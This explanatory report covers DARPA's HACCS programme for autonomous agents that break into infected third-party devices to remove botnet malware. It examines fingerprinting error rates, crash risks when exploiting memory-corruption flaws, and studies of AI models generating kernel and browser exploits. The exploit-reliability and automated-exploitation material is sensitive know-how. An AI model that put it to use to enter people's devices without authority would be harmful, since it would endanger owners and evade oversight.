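# Autonomous agents that remove botnet malware from other people's devices: reliability, containment and proof of safety

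## What is a botnet-removing agent, and why would anyone build one?

A botnet is a large set of internet-connected devices that someone has hijacked and controls as a group. A removal agent is software that enters one of those devices, or the network around it, to disable the malware there, and that chooses at least some of its own steps. The device's owner takes no part and often does not know the device is infected. The fullest public design for such software comes from Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS), a research programme for which the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) invited bids in 2017.

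### How a home router joins a botnet

A home router is a small computer that connects a household's laptops, phones and printer to the internet. Like any computer, it runs software with flaws. A publicly disclosed flaw that many devices still have is a known vulnerability, or "n-day". The manufacturer may release a fix, but many households never install it. An exploit is input or code that uses a vulnerability to gain access to a device. An attacker with an exploit for one model of router can try it on every router of that model that is reachable from the internet.

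Once inside, the attacker installs an implant, the malware that makes this router part of the botnet. The implant contacts a command server, a computer from which the botnet's operator sends orders. *Master of Puppets* (Saito and Stringhini, 2015) draws on the server software of Cutwail, one of the largest spam botnets between 2007 and 2012. It describes how the server sends orders to the hijacked machines and receives reports back.

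Owners rarely notice the implant because it lies dormant most of the time, according to Defense One's *DARPA Wants to Find Botnets Before They Attack*. When an order arrives, the router may send junk email or join thousands of other devices in flooding a website with traffic until the site fails. The household sees a slow connection at worst, and the website's owner bears the loss, so the people best placed to clean the router have little reason to do it.

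Neglect of this kind contributes to large botnets. Angelos Keromytis managed the HACCS program for DARPA and briefed prospective bidders in July 2017. *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (Keromytis, 2017) charted botnets of millions of devices and cited a 2015 Verizon report that found 99.9% of the vulnerabilities attackers exploited had been public for over a year. Known vulnerabilities are also useful to a removal agent, which can enter a router through the same flaw the malware used unless the malware has closed it.

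### Why the existing remedies leave the router infected

Police, or a company with a court order, can seize a botnet's command server. The implant on an infected router then contacts a server that the botnet's operator no longer controls, and the attacks may stop. But the implant and the vulnerability remain on the router. The operator can resume the attacks if a second server is ready, and a rival can break in through the same flaw. Saito and Stringhini devised attacks on Cutwail's command software that made its spamming less effective, but such attacks also leave every implant in place.

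Some botnets have no central server to seize. According to Keromytis, operators had adapted to countermeasures in ways that included peer-to-peer control, in which infected devices pass orders to one another, and control through social networks.

The usual alternative is incident response, in which someone notices the infection, traces it to an owner, and gets the device cleaned. For the router, an internet provider must match an address to a customer and warn that customer, who must then believe the warning and know how to reset and update the router. This is feasible for one household, but in *Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyber-adversary Systems (HACCS)* (2017), the solicitation that set out the programme, DARPA judged that incident response takes too much time and too many resources to work at the scale of a botnet. Keromytis added that most infected devices lie outside US jurisdiction.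 Better security on the Pentagon's own networks would not help much either, because most of a botnet sits in what DARPA calls "gray space", meaning networks owned by neither the botnet's operator nor whoever is trying to remove it.

The remaining option is active defence, which means accessing the infected devices themselves. DARPA objected that the tools were "insufficiently precise and predictable in their behavior". A crude tool might disable the router's implant by crashing the router, and the household would lose its internet connection and perhaps its telephone and burglar alarm. Any change beyond disabling the implant is a side effect. Keromytis rated action against individual infected devices as feasible in principle but "unreliable and unsafe", and named three self-spreading programs, Welchia, Santy and Hajime. Keromytis also noted that such action was illegal for private companies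 and brought them no reward.

These arguments come from an agency making the case for its own programme, and neither document quantifies the delays in incident response or the damage done by earlier tools. The point about seized servers doesn't depend on such figures, because it follows from where the implant is.

### What DARPA asked for

HACCS was to investigate whether autonomous agents could counter implants safely and reliably at internet scale. Keromytis gave three technical reasons for trying in 2017: better analysis of network traffic, programs that find and exploit software flaws automatically, and software agents that used artificial intelligence.

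The system had to work "even if the owners of botnet-conscripted networks are unaware of the infection" and do nothing to help, and this requirement shaped the others. The agent's operators cannot count on anyone in the household to confirm the router's model, mention that a medical alarm depends on it, or restart it if the removal goes wrong. They must work out such details remotely, and the agent must have its own safeguards. Defense One described the aim as disabling malware without the owners ever knowing, but DARPA stated in the solicitation that stealth was not a priority for the agents.

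DARPA divided the work into four technical areas, with separate teams working in parallel.

**Find and fingerprint.** Teams would locate infected networks by identifying botnet traffic, including disguised command traffic. They would then fingerprint the devices on those networks, inferring each device's type and software version from its network behaviour. The router's fingerprint should be precise enough to show which known vulnerabilities it probably has. Fingerprinting is hard on home networks because all the devices in a house usually share one public address, so a suspicious message could come from the router or from a laptop behind it. By the end of the programme, DARPA wanted coverage of 80% of the world's internet addresses at 95% accuracy.

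The teams responsible for inserting agents would build software that turns public descriptions of vulnerabilities, sometimes only a paragraph of English, into working exploits. The final target was 1,000 exploits. Keromytis told bidders that undisclosed flaws were out of scope. The exploits could not disrupt the router's normal functions, and DARPA asked bidders to explain how theirs would stay safe even if the fingerprinting was wrong about the device.

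To neutralise an implant on a computer behind a clean router, the agent would enter through the router. It might then reach the computer by lateral movement (going from one device to another inside the same network), or stay on the router and block the implant's traffic. DARPA allowed for both. It also wanted the agent to shut itself down cleanly once it had finished or had determined that the network contained no botnet. Keromytis allowed that an agent might remain for a limited time to keep new implants out, if the rules of operation permitted it. These rules limit where an agent may go and what it may do, and state when it must stop. DARPA set targets for testing the agent on up to 10,000 simulated networks and for formally verifying 95% of its code. Formal verification is mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification under stated assumptions.

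**Integrate.** A single contractor would combine the parts into one system, supply the means of disabling implants, and run the evaluation. DARPA barred this contractor from the other three areas to avoid a conflict of interest. The contractor would still be evaluating a system that contained its own disabling methods, so Keromytis planned independent validation by DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

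The schedule had three 16-month phases, four years in all, with an assumed start in April 2018. The tests were to become larger and more realistic until the whole system took part in a military exercise.

DARPA left the question of permission to others. When a bidder asked whether the programme implied authority for offensive operations, Keromytis answered that doctrine, operational authorities and the legal framework were outside its technical scope. The finished technology would go to "operational partners with the appropriate legal authorities". Another bidder asked about power grids and factories. Keromytis replied that these could fall within the third-party networks that HACCS covered, and that whether an agent should act there would depend on its rules of operation.

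### Who built it, and what became of it

DARPA received 30 bids, according to ExecutiveBiz. The first known winners, in April 2018, were Sotera Defense Solutions ($7.3 million) and Aarno Labs ($6.5 million), according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *DARPA hires two trusted computing companies to devise cyber security* (2018). Kudu Dynamics followed the same month with $7.9 million, according to the same magazine's *Kudu Dynamics joins DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security* (2018). ExecutiveBiz lists two more awards, $8.7 million to Systems Technology and Research and $7.5 million to Arizona State University, with work due to end by April 2022.

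GrammaTech, a software analysis company, announced a four-year, $6.2 million DARPA contract for autonomous agents against botnets. It had been working on the project with Assured Information Security since April 2018. GrammaTech did not name DARPA's HACCS program in the announcement, but the dates and description fit that program.

Packet Forensics has the largest known total. It received $1.2 million in the late summer of 2018 and then two additions of $10 million each, according to Military and Aerospace Electronics' *Packet Forensics pursues DARPA trusted computing project to devise cyber security*. A DARPA spokesperson quoted by Defense One said the company's original contract was part of the work of finding and fingerprinting botnets. SAM Daily's *Award Notice for Harnessing Autonomy for Countering Cyberadversary Systems (HACCS)* (2021) lists a much smaller award, $426,992 to the security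 firm Trail of Bits in January 2021, under a different solicitation number from the one DARPA used in 2017.

These contracts, including GrammaTech's, have a combined face value of about $66 million. Actual spending may be lower, since DARPA committed only $625,000 of the $8.7 million for Systems Technology and Research at signing. DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019) lists $15.2 million for HACCS in fiscal year 2018, $19.0 million for 2019, and a request for $22.5 million for 2020.

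DARPA's own text indicates that the programme targets malware on devices belonging to neutral third parties, which makes the project contentious. Military and Aerospace Electronics repeatedly described the target as malware on compromised military devices, so press accounts of the programme need some care.

The results are much harder to find than the contracts. In the 2019 budget document, DARPA planned to test agents in synthetic environments that year and in "contained environments" the next, and to work out with future users how the technology might fit their existing systems. According to Munoz's article *DARPA sees 'rich space' for advanced AI in cyber operations*, DARPA's acting director, Peter Highnam, told reporters in the summer of 2020 that HACCS was making strides in bringing AI into cyber operations, but the article gives no figures. DARPA now lists the programme as complete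 on a web page that contains no results.

Searches found no public account of a HACCS agent entering a real owner's device, and no public statement of whether the programme met its targets. They also found no final report and no research papers that credit HACCS funding. Such papers may still exist, since researchers often acknowledge a contract by its number and leave out the programme's name. There are probably unpublished final reports too, since each contractor owed DARPA a final technical report.

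The lack of published results from HACCS is weak evidence that it failed, because DARPA warned from the start that some contractors would need its permission to publish. The agency does announce successes in this field when it can. In *Defense Innovation and Research*, Highnam (2021) told a Senate subcommittee that another DARPA programme, which traces cyberattacks to the people behind them, had contributed to the indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers. But an indictment is public by nature, and a government that had entered strangers' routers would have more reason to keep that secret. HACCS provides a detailed list of requirements for removal agents but almost no evidence on whether anyone can meet them.

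### Three degrees of autonomy

Methods of cleaning other people's devices differ in how much the software decides. With a fixed command, people make nearly all the decisions. They choose which infected routers to act on, write one command, test it on a router of the same model and send it. The software on the infected router only carries out the command. A mistake in the command will affect every router that receives it, but the senders know which routers those are and can stop sending it.

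No person selects the individual devices that a self-spreading program enters. Its author writes a rule for finding the next target, and the program uses each router it enters to reach others. Its actions on each device may be fixed in advance, but the author may have no way to recall it. Welchia and Hajime, both on Keromytis's list of unsafe precedents, spread this way.

An agent that plans its own route is given a goal and limits, and works out the steps itself. After entering the router, it might detect suspicious traffic from a computer in the next room and decide whether to move to that computer or block the traffic at the router. People may still choose which network the agent enters, but they do not approve each move, and they cannot test every sequence of moves beforehand because they only partly know the home network's layout. HACCS aimed to develop such agents as part of a system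 that would eventually find, enter and clean infected devices "without any human involvement", as Defense One put it.

An agent's ability to plan does not determine how far it spreads. A simple program that cannot plan can spread across the whole internet, and a sophisticated agent can stay inside one household's network. DARPA wanted agents that could both move and plan, so it asked bidders to limit both abilities by setting a boundary on lateral movement and conditions under which the agent must stop.

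## How does an agent decide which devices are infected, and how often is it wrong?

An agent that can plan its own route still has to start in the right network, so its operators need reason to believe that an infected device is there. That belief depends on a chain of inferences. An observer notices traffic that looks like a botnet's, traces it to an internet address, works out which device behind the address sent it, and infers that device's model and software version. HACCS gave most of this work to a system that examines networks from outside. The agent would then look for the implant from inside.

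Errors accumulate across the four steps. If each step is right 95% of the time and errors are independent, all four are right about 81% of the time.

### From suspicious traffic to one device

Two kinds of traffic can expose malware on a home security camera. The malware checks in with its command server, and an observer can pick out those messages by knowing the server's address or recognising their pattern. When orders arrive, the camera also sends attack traffic. Attacks are conspicuous but often brief, so DARPA wanted a system that could identify botnet members in or near real time. Command traffic lasts longer, but operators disguise it. DARPA required bidders to explain how they would uncover these hidden channels and find every member of a new botnet.

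The household's devices share one public address, so the agent needs other evidence to identify the camera. A camera tends to repeat the same few connections all day, while a laptop's traffic changes with what its user is doing.

The last step is to fingerprint the device. *A Survey on Device Behavior Fingerprinting* (Sánchez Sánchez, Jorquera Valero and colleagues, 2020) distinguishes between identifying a device's type (such as a camera), its model, and the individual unit. A removal agent doesn't need to identify the individual unit, but it does need to know the model and software version, because the manufacturer may have fixed a vulnerability between versions.

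### Watching, probing and taking over the server

Passive analysis means reading the traffic that devices send anyway. It disturbs nothing and can cover many devices at once. But the observer needs access to the network, usually through an internet provider, and large networks often keep only a sample of their traffic, with one packet in a hundred a common default. *Evaluating Machine Learning-Based IoT Device Identification Models for Security Applications* (Maali, Alrawi and McCann, 2025) re-ran published methods for identifying devices on traffic from 90 devices in British and American laboratories. The methods' scores fell by about 70% on average when the traffic was sampled.

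Passive analysis can also be slow. *DeviceRadar* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes a camera that looked up a server's name only about once an hour. It used eleven names in all, but looked up five of them only right after joining the network. An observer who relies on those lookups could watch for days without seeing all eleven.

Active probing is faster. The observer sends a device a request and infers from the reply what the device is and what software it is running. But a probe from the internet normally stops at the router, and a reply that reveals a vulnerable software version doesn't show that anyone has exploited it. Sivanathan, Warren and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable IoT Traffic Representations for Cross-Network Device Identification*, also warn that uncontrolled scans may disrupt devices with little computing power, the kind that make up many botnets. DARPA let bidders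 combine active, passive and indirect techniques with existing data sets.

An agent that controls a seized command server has much better evidence of infection. Implants connect to the server by themselves, as they did in the PlugX operation, and a clean device would almost never send the botnet's private opening message. The exceptions are mostly other researchers running copies of the malware. The connection also solves part of the address problem, because a reply sent over it reaches the infected device even if other equipment sits between the device and the server.

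Seizing a server identifies only the members of one botnet that are switched on and still trying to reach it. Peer-to-peer botnets have no such server, although researchers can sometimes query the infected devices directly. *How to Count Bots in Longitudinal Datasets of IP Addresses* (Böck, Levin and colleagues, 2023) reports that each device in one such botnet, Hajime, returns a key that it generates anew whenever it restarts. HACCS was meant to work against botnets in general, so it could not rely on seizing a server.

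### Why an address does not identify a device

The household's devices share one address because the router performs network address translation (NAT). The router replaces each device's private address with its own public one and keeps a table so that replies reach the right device. According to Li and colleagues, NAT hides the original source address and port number and combines the devices' traffic totals, but leaves the destination visible. An internet provider can therefore see that a device in the house is contacting a command server, but has to separate the traffic by device to find out which one.

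*Managing Networked IoT Assets Using Practical and Scalable Traffic Inference* (Pashamokhtari, 2023) describes a method for identifying devices from flow records, the summaries that providers keep of each connection. The method combines a statistical model of device behaviour with a list of the cloud services each device uses. It cut false positives by 75% compared with related work while losing few correct identifications.

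Many providers add a second layer, carrier-grade NAT, which puts many households behind one address. IPv4, the older address system, has only 4.3 billion addresses, and the registries had run out of free ones by the early 2010s. Giotsas and Fayed (2025), of the network company Cloudflare, report in *One IP address, many users* that a single IPv4 address may now be shared by hundreds or even thousands of users, most often in Africa and parts of Asia. The camera's implant can still connect out to its server, but nobody on the internet can open a connection in to the household's router. A botnet can therefore include devices that an agent cannot reach by the route HACCS envisaged.

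A virtual private network (VPN) also obscures the source of an attack. It carries a customer's traffic through an encrypted tunnel and releases it from the VPN company's server, so an observer who traces an attack to that server's address finds the company rather than the customer. Li and colleagues conclude that only packet sizes and directions remain reliable across both NAT and VPNs.

An observer can at least learn which addresses are likely to be shared. Giotsas and Fayed trained a classifier on roughly 1.3 million addresses to distinguish those used by carrier-grade NAT, by VPNs or proxies, and by single customers. It was 98% accurate, and most of its errors were VPN or proxy addresses that it classified as carrier-grade NAT. But knowing that an address is shared doesn't show which of its users has the infected device.

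Internet providers also reassign IP addresses. Böck and colleagues cite measurements in which the Spanish provider Telefónica reassigned about 90% of its addresses at exact 24-hour intervals. Under such a schedule, a six-hour-old detection has a one in four chance of pointing to the wrong household or to nobody.

The same turnover inflates estimates of botnet size. Böck and colleagues' formula implies that an always-connected device will appear under 1 + *T*/*d* addresses on average, where *T* is how long researchers watch and *d* is how long the provider leaves each address with a customer. If addresses change daily and researchers watch for a week, one camera looks like eight devices. *Dynamic IP Addresses*, from the internet measurement group CAIDA, gives an extreme case from 2001, with about 180,000 infected addresses in any two hours but more than 4 million over roughly a week.

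Böck and colleagues correct for this by estimating *d* separately for each provider. They estimate that their counts of the Hajime and Mirai botnets over 28 days are 51.6% and 69.1% more accurate, respectively, than those of the best earlier techniques. This helps measure a botnet's size, but is much less useful to an agent, which needs to know where one particular camera is now. Longer records would help, but Böck (2024) notes that addresses commonly count as personal information, which raises doubts about whether collecting them is lawful.

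The newer addressing system, IPv6, has enough addresses for every device to have its own, which removes much of the need for sharing. But it has far too many addresses to scan one by one, and many devices change theirs regularly for privacy. Research has not fully caught up with IPv6. Azizi, Okui and colleagues (2025), in *From Flows to Functions*, discarded all IPv6 traffic before testing their method. DARPA told bidders to deal with IPv6, NAT and VPNs, yet it measured coverage as a percentage of the "global IP address space", which makes sense only for IPv4.

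### How well fingerprinting works outside the laboratory

Fingerprinting models tend to be most accurate on the network where they were trained. Sivanathan and colleagues used more than 18 million flow records from household devices, collected in 2016 and 2025. Their main models identified the 2025 devices with 89% to 92% accuracy. They then tested models trained at one site on a different university campus, without retraining, using ten kinds of device found at both sites. Accuracy fell to 78% for the best model and 59% for the worst.

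Recognition rates varied widely between devices, which the average doesn't show. The best model recognised six of the ten kinds more than 80% of the time, but it recognised an Ikea smart-home hub only 30% of the time. A hub relays messages for the bulbs and sensors around it, so its traffic depends on what else the household owns.

*GeMID* (Kostas, Kostas and colleagues, 2024) explains why so many methods for identifying devices work poorly on networks other than the one they were trained on. Researchers often describe a device by statistics such as the average gap between packets, which partly measure the speed and congestion of the local network. Kostas and colleagues instead used details from individual packets, and trained and tested on the same models of device in Britain and the United States. Their average F1 score was between 0.75 and 0.82. (F1 combines precision, the share of a model's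 identifications that are right, with recall, the share of the real devices that it finds; 1 is perfect.) A Ring doorbell scored above 0.99 in every pairing of sites, but an Amazon Echo Dot never reached 0.6. Combining the predictions for many packets raised the average to 0.89.

These methods also become less accurate over time. Maali and colleagues re-ran a method that Sivanathan and others had published in 2018 with a reported accuracy of 99%. On a stricter measure, where 1 is again a perfect score, it scored 0.87 at first, 0.80 after three months and 0.29 after six. Another method's score fell by 19% within a week. Moving identical devices between the two countries lowered the methods' scores by between 7.5% and 74%. These tests are harsh, because an operator would retrain its models. But an operator fingerprinting most of the internet can't collect labelled examples from every household,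 and Pashamokhtari found that models became less accurate over time and across homes even among 12 real households.

A removal agent will also meet devices that its designers have never seen. Azizi and colleagues trained a system on 13 device types and then added traffic from 22 others, which it should have labelled "unknown". Precision fell from 0.98 to 0.79. The system rejected ten of the new types more than 99% of the time and three more over half the time, but it often mistook the remaining nine for types it knew. About half of the wrong identifications it accepted were for a single model, a JVCKenwood camera. Precision for that camera dropped by as much as 0.90, so in the worst case at least nine in ten of the system's reports of that camera were wrong.

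Some published scores are too high. Maali and colleagues tried to reproduce one earlier evaluation and found that its code tested the models on their training data. Kostas and Kostas (2026), in *IoT Device Identification with Machine Learning*, warn about session identifiers, which are numbers shared by packets from the same connection. If some of those packets are in the training set and others in the test set, a model can score well by recognising the connection without learning anything about the device.

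Two gaps in these studies matter more for a removal agent than any of these scores. First, the studies identify the make and model at best, and none measures how often a method gets the software version right. DARPA singled out techniques for linking particular versions to distinctive traffic, which suggests that it regarded this as unsolved in 2017. Second, Kostas and colleagues, like earlier researchers, trained on healthy devices, but an agent would need to identify infected ones, which send the implant's traffic as well as their own.

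### What 95% accuracy would mean

DARPA raised its detection targets with each phase of HACCS.

| Phase | Share of the address space covered | Accuracy of botnet detection and network fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 80% |
| 2 | 25% | 90% |
| 3 | 80% | 95% |

The solicitation doesn't define accuracy, and it gives a single figure for detecting botnets and fingerprinting networks, although either can fail without the other. Accuracy commonly means the share of all verdicts that are correct. Clean devices usually far outnumber infected ones, and Maali and colleagues reject this measure for such unbalanced data. If 1% of devices are infected, a program that labels every device clean is 99% accurate but finds no botnets.

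Two other measures are more informative: sensitivity, the share of infected devices that a detector flags, and specificity, the share of clean devices that it leaves alone. Suppose that a detector examines 1,000,000 devices, of which 10,000 are infected, and that both figures are 95%. It flags 9,500 of the infected devices and 5% of the 990,000 clean ones, which is 49,500. Only 9,500 of the 59,000 flagged devices, or 16%, are infected. The detector would still meet the final HACCS target on the everyday definition of accuracy, because it classifies 95% of all devices correctly.

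Almost all the improvement has to come from specificity. Raising it to 99.9%, with sensitivity still at 95%, reduces the false alarms from 49,500 to 990, and the infected share of flagged devices rises to about 91%. That share depends on how common the infection is. If only one device in a thousand is infected, the better detector finds 950 of them and raises 999 false alarms, so slightly more than half of the devices it flags are clean. False alarms also accumulate when the system runs continuously. At 99.9% specificity per day, and assuming each day's errors are independent, it would flag about 3% of clean devices at least once in a month.

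A second test can clear most of the wrongly flagged devices. Suppose the operators of the 95% detector recheck all 59,000 flagged devices with an equally accurate method that makes unrelated mistakes. Then 9,025 infected devices and 2,475 clean ones stay flagged, and the infected share rises from 16% to 78%. Unrelated mistakes are hard to ensure, though, because two programs that read the same traffic from the same shared address are likely to make the same errors. A device's report to a seized server, where one exists, is more independent evidence.

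Once inside a network, the agent can run its own check and shut down if it finds no botnet. That limits the damage from a false alarm, but the agent has already broken into the network. With the 95% detector, the most common outcome would be that the agent enters a clean device and leaves again.

### Clean devices and wrong models

Entering a clean device and mistaking an infected device for another model are errors that need different remedies. The owner of a clean device bears all the risk of the intrusion and gains nothing, because there is no infection to remove. Operators can enter fewer clean devices by requiring stronger evidence before they act, but this leaves more infected devices in the botnet. The trade seems good for an agent that enters without permission, since a missed device is no worse off than before.

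Stronger evidence of infection does not reduce the risk of misidentifying the device. An observer can be certain that a house contains an implant and still mistake its camera for a different model. The agent then sends an exploit built for other software, which may crash the camera. The remedy is to refuse to act on unfamiliar devices. Azizi and colleagues used such a rule, rejecting any device whose match to the known fingerprints was unusually weak, but it failed to reject nine unfamiliar types.

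A rough estimate of the combined detection and fingerprinting error assumes that 91% of flagged devices are infected, as with the better detector, and that fingerprinting is right 78% of the time, as in the best result from the second campus. If the errors are independent, about 71 of every 100 flagged devices are both infected and correctly identified, 20 are infected but would be treated as the wrong model, and nine are clean. With this detector, fingerprinting causes more errors than detection does. The estimate does not account for the software version.

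## Can software break into a device without disrupting it?

A removal agent has to enter a device through a software flaw, and the risk of disrupting the device depends largely on the kind of flaw. The agent can exploit some flaws with little danger to the device. To exploit others, it has to corrupt the device's memory, and a failed attempt can shut the device down.

### Why some exploits crash devices

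Suppose the infected device is a home security camera whose owner never changed the factory password. An agent that logs in with that password uses the camera as designed, and a wrong password produces only an error message. Exploiting a logic flaw, where the program runs as written but was written incorrectly, is usually almost as safe. The camera's control page might not check whether a visitor has logged in (an authentication bypass), or it might pass text from a form to the operating system as a command (command injection). Exploiting either flaw leaves the program running normally.

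Memory-corruption flaws are more dangerous. A program stores incoming data near information it needs to run, such as the location of its next instruction. The flaw lets an outsider write to memory that should be off limits, and the exploit's author has to predict what is stored there. If the prediction is correct, the agent gains control of the program, but a wrong prediction overwrites something the program needs and usually crashes it. The camera may restart a crashed web server within seconds, but if the kernel, the core of the operating system, crashes, the whole camera stops.

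Researchers look for different evidence depending on the kind of flaw. *ReproBench* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested AI systems on 30 flaws in the built-in software of internet-connected devices, ten each of three kinds. The expected proof was a crash for memory corruption, the effect of a command for command injection, and access without a login for authentication bypass.

Breaking in through logic flaws or passwords carries some risk too. *Cochise* (2026), a paper on AI agents that test networks by breaking into them, warns that password attacks can lock out accounts. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) notes that commands injected into a database can alter or delete its data. An agent's designers can reduce these risks by limiting password guesses and leaving out destructive commands, but they can't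 remove the risky step of a memory-corruption exploit because that step is how the agent gets in.

### Other ways entry can do harm

Some crashed devices stay down until someone unplugs them and plugs them back in. Entry can also do less obvious harm:

- A reboot interrupts whatever the device was doing. For a medical monitor that may mean a gap in the readings.
- The agent can use up the device's memory. Cheap cameras and routers have little to spare, so another program may fail hours later, when nobody connects the failure with the entry.
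- The device can lose its settings. Restarting often discards unsaved changes, and a crash in the middle of saving can damage the stored settings.
- The agent can leave a door open for others. It may switch off a protection or open a connection to get in, and another intruder can use the opening if the agent doesn't close it.

The scans that locate and identify devices can cause harm before the software breaks into any of them. Lin and colleagues tested AI agents on a university network of about 8,000 machines and warned that large scans can degrade critical services much as a flood of attack traffic does. One of the researchers watched the agents at all times and could stop them, while a member of the university's IT staff monitored the network for problems. A HACCS agent would have no such observer inside the network.

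Devices on which a crash would do the most harm may also be among the easiest to break into. *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*, a study by the AI company Anthropic (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), notes that industrial control systems and medical devices often have fixed maintenance windows, uptime guarantees or firmware that only the vendor can change. Known vulnerabilities therefore stay unpatched on them for longer.

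### What HACCS asked for

DARPA required exploits to be non-disruptive, even when used on misidentified devices. It also set targets for the number of exploits and the kinds of flaw they covered.

| Phase | Exploits for known vulnerabilities | Additional kinds of flaw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 |
| 2 | 100 | 2 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 2 |

The stated aim was to extend automated analysis beyond memory corruption to other kinds of flaw. Keromytis gave command injection and authentication bypass as examples, and DARPA was also interested in reused passwords. Exploiting these weaknesses is also less likely to crash a device than exploiting memory corruption.

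None of these targets limits how often an exploit may disrupt a device. Keromytis listed "stability of exploits" as a measure of progress, but neither the briefing nor the solicitation gives a threshold. A team could have met the final target, as written, with 1,000 exploits that each crashed one device in ten. But DARPA named measuring stability and side effects as one of the main research challenges, and Keromytis told bidders to quantify any side effects they couldn't avoid.

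The requirement about misidentified devices is especially hard to meet with memory corruption, because the layout of memory changes between software versions. In *Aftershock*, Shehada and Qian (2026) had an AI agent write 17 exploits for the Android kernel and then adapt each one to two other versions. All 34 adaptations worked. Moving to a later version on the same branch required updating details such as memory addresses, and moving to a neighbouring branch often required replacing whole components. An agent that misjudged the version would use an unadapted exploit with the wrong addresses. Shehada and Qian did not test what happens in that case.

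As a safeguard, an exploit can check the device before doing anything irreversible. The seven most reliable exploits in *Aftershock* either did not depend on chance or could retry safely, because they checked the memory layout before writing to it. An exploit built this way might stop without causing harm on a device model it wasn't written for. Exploiting a logic flaw is another option, since a device without the flaw will usually just reject the request.

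Xiao and colleagues came closer to testing the wrong-version case. They had AI models write programs that crash Firefox's JavaScript engine, and ran each program on both the vulnerable version and the repaired one. A program counted only if it crashed the vulnerable version but not the repaired one. For full exploits, though, they checked only that the exploit failed to take control of the repaired version, which doesn't rule out a crash.

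### How to measure stability

Testers measure an exploit's stability by running it many times, each time on a fresh copy of the system, and recording how often it works without a crash. They then repeat the trials with other software versions, workloads and hardware.

The most thorough public measurements come from *Playing for K(H)eaps* (Zeng, Chen and colleagues, 2022), which tested public exploits for 17 memory-corruption flaws in the Linux kernel. The researchers ran each exploit 5,000 times on a virtual machine (a simulated computer), first with the machine idle and then with a web-server test occupying about 81% of its processors. A run ended when the exploit succeeded or the kernel crashed, so nearly every failure was a crash. The table gives the results for the basic exploits, without added stabilising techniques, and the averages are calculated from the paper's figures for each exploit.

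| | Idle machine | Busy machine |
|---|---|---|
| Average success rate | 52% | 26% |
| Exploits that succeeded more than 90% of the time | 6 | 2 |
| Exploits that succeeded less than 10% of the time | 3 | 10 |

Fifteen of the 17 exploits did worse on the busy machine. One exploit's success rate fell from 99.34% on the idle machine to 22.80% on the busy one, which it crashed about three times in four. Other programs use the same memory and disturb the layout that the exploit depends on. One of the kernel's memory pools handled about one operation a second on each processor when the machine was idle, and nearly 58,000 when it was busy. An infected camera that is flooding a website with traffic is also busy, so if the agent's operators wait for attack traffic before they act, the agent may try to break in when the risk of a crash is highest.

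Stabilising techniques can make exploits much more reliable. The best single technique raised one exploit's success rate on the busy machine from 0.14% to 99.70%. But experts were poor judges of which technique to use. Zeng and colleagues interviewed 11 kernel specialists, and seven believed that filling the gaps in memory beforehand would help with every type of flaw in the study. On idle machines, it made nine of the 17 exploits less reliable, and one exploit's success rate fell from 97.64% to 0.10%.

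These figures can't be applied directly to routers. The exploits need a program already running on the machine, whereas a removal agent has to enter from outside. Zeng and colleagues also put all 17 flaws into one kernel version on simulated computers with at least 2 GB of memory, which is more than many household devices have. The results do show that a success rate measured under one workload may be a poor guide to the rate under another.

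Hardware can also affect whether an exploit works. Shehada and Qian had their AI agent adapt nine exploits to real Google phones, and 12 of 14 trials succeeded. Both failures involved the same exploit, which worked on a Pixel 10 but not on a Pixel 9, where the timing of operations was different.

Showing that disruption is rare takes many trials. If an exploit disrupts one device in 1,000, a tester has to run it about 3,000 times for a 95% chance of seeing at least one disruption. Ten trials without a disruption are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true disruption rate of up to about 26%. Each result also applies only to the conditions tested. Running one exploit 3,000 times on every combination of five firmware versions, two workloads and three hardware revisions would take about 90,000 runs. Doing the same for the 1,000 exploits in the final HACCS target would take about 90 million.

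Virtual machines make that many trials conceivable, but many household devices are hard to simulate. A study by He and colleagues found that AI systems almost always failed to get a device's software running when the software was unavailable or depended on special hardware. Physical devices are slow to test because someone has to restore them between trials, which is why Shehada and Qian tried only nine of their 17 exploits on phones.

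### What AI systems can produce

Automated exploit generation is older than today's AI models. According to *SoK*, a survey of automated attacks on operating-system kernels, it began with small, simple programs, and kernel exploits still typically require much skilled work. Large language models have reduced that work considerably.

*From CVE Entries to Verifiable Exploits* (2025) describes CVE-GENIE, a team of AI agents that takes entries from the public catalogue of vulnerabilities (CVE), rebuilds the vulnerable program and attacks it. According to *FORGE* (2026), it reproduced 51% of 841 vulnerabilities at $2.77 each. Results depend heavily on the target. *LLM Agents for Automated Web Vulnerability Reproduction* (2025) reports that the best three of 20 agents handled flaws in simple software libraries well, but consistently failed on services that had several components and required a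 login.

By 2026, AI models could exploit much harder targets, although they still caused crashes more often than they gained control. Xiao and colleagues gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview Windows kernel software from before and after the repair of 21 flaws. It crashed the kernel through 18 of them and gained full control through eight. With 18 Firefox flaws, it produced 14 crashes and eight working exploits. *ExploitBench* (2026) found a similar gap in the JavaScript engine of Google's Chromium browser, where publicly available models mostly got little further than a crash. An unreleased model ran its own code through 18 of 41 flaws. A removal agent needs to avoid crashes, even though they can help an attacker develop a working exploit.

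Shehada and Qian went further than most by measuring how reliable their AI-written exploits were. They started with 10,301 published Linux vulnerabilities and narrowed them to 152 that looked usable on Android. An agent running on an OpenAI model triggered 38 of these and turned 17 into working exploits. Including failed attempts, each working exploit cost $1,692. At that price, 1,000 exploits would cost about $1.7 million, a small fraction of the known HACCS contracts, though the team would have to find enough suitable flaws.

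They then ran each of the 17 exploits ten times on fresh virtual phones, counting a run as successful only if the exploit took control without crashing the kernel. The median success rate was 90%. Seven exploits succeeded every time, but two succeeded only 30% and 10% of the time. When asked to improve unreliable exploits, the agent raised one's success rate from 40% to 100% for $7.76, but another stayed at 30% after more than $300 of work.

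An exploit can get a perfect score in this test and still be unsafe for a removal agent. To pass, an exploit had to switch off enforcement of Android's main security policy, which would leave a real owner's phone open to other intruders. In one failed attempt, the exploit gained full control but corrupted the kernel so badly that later operations stalled.

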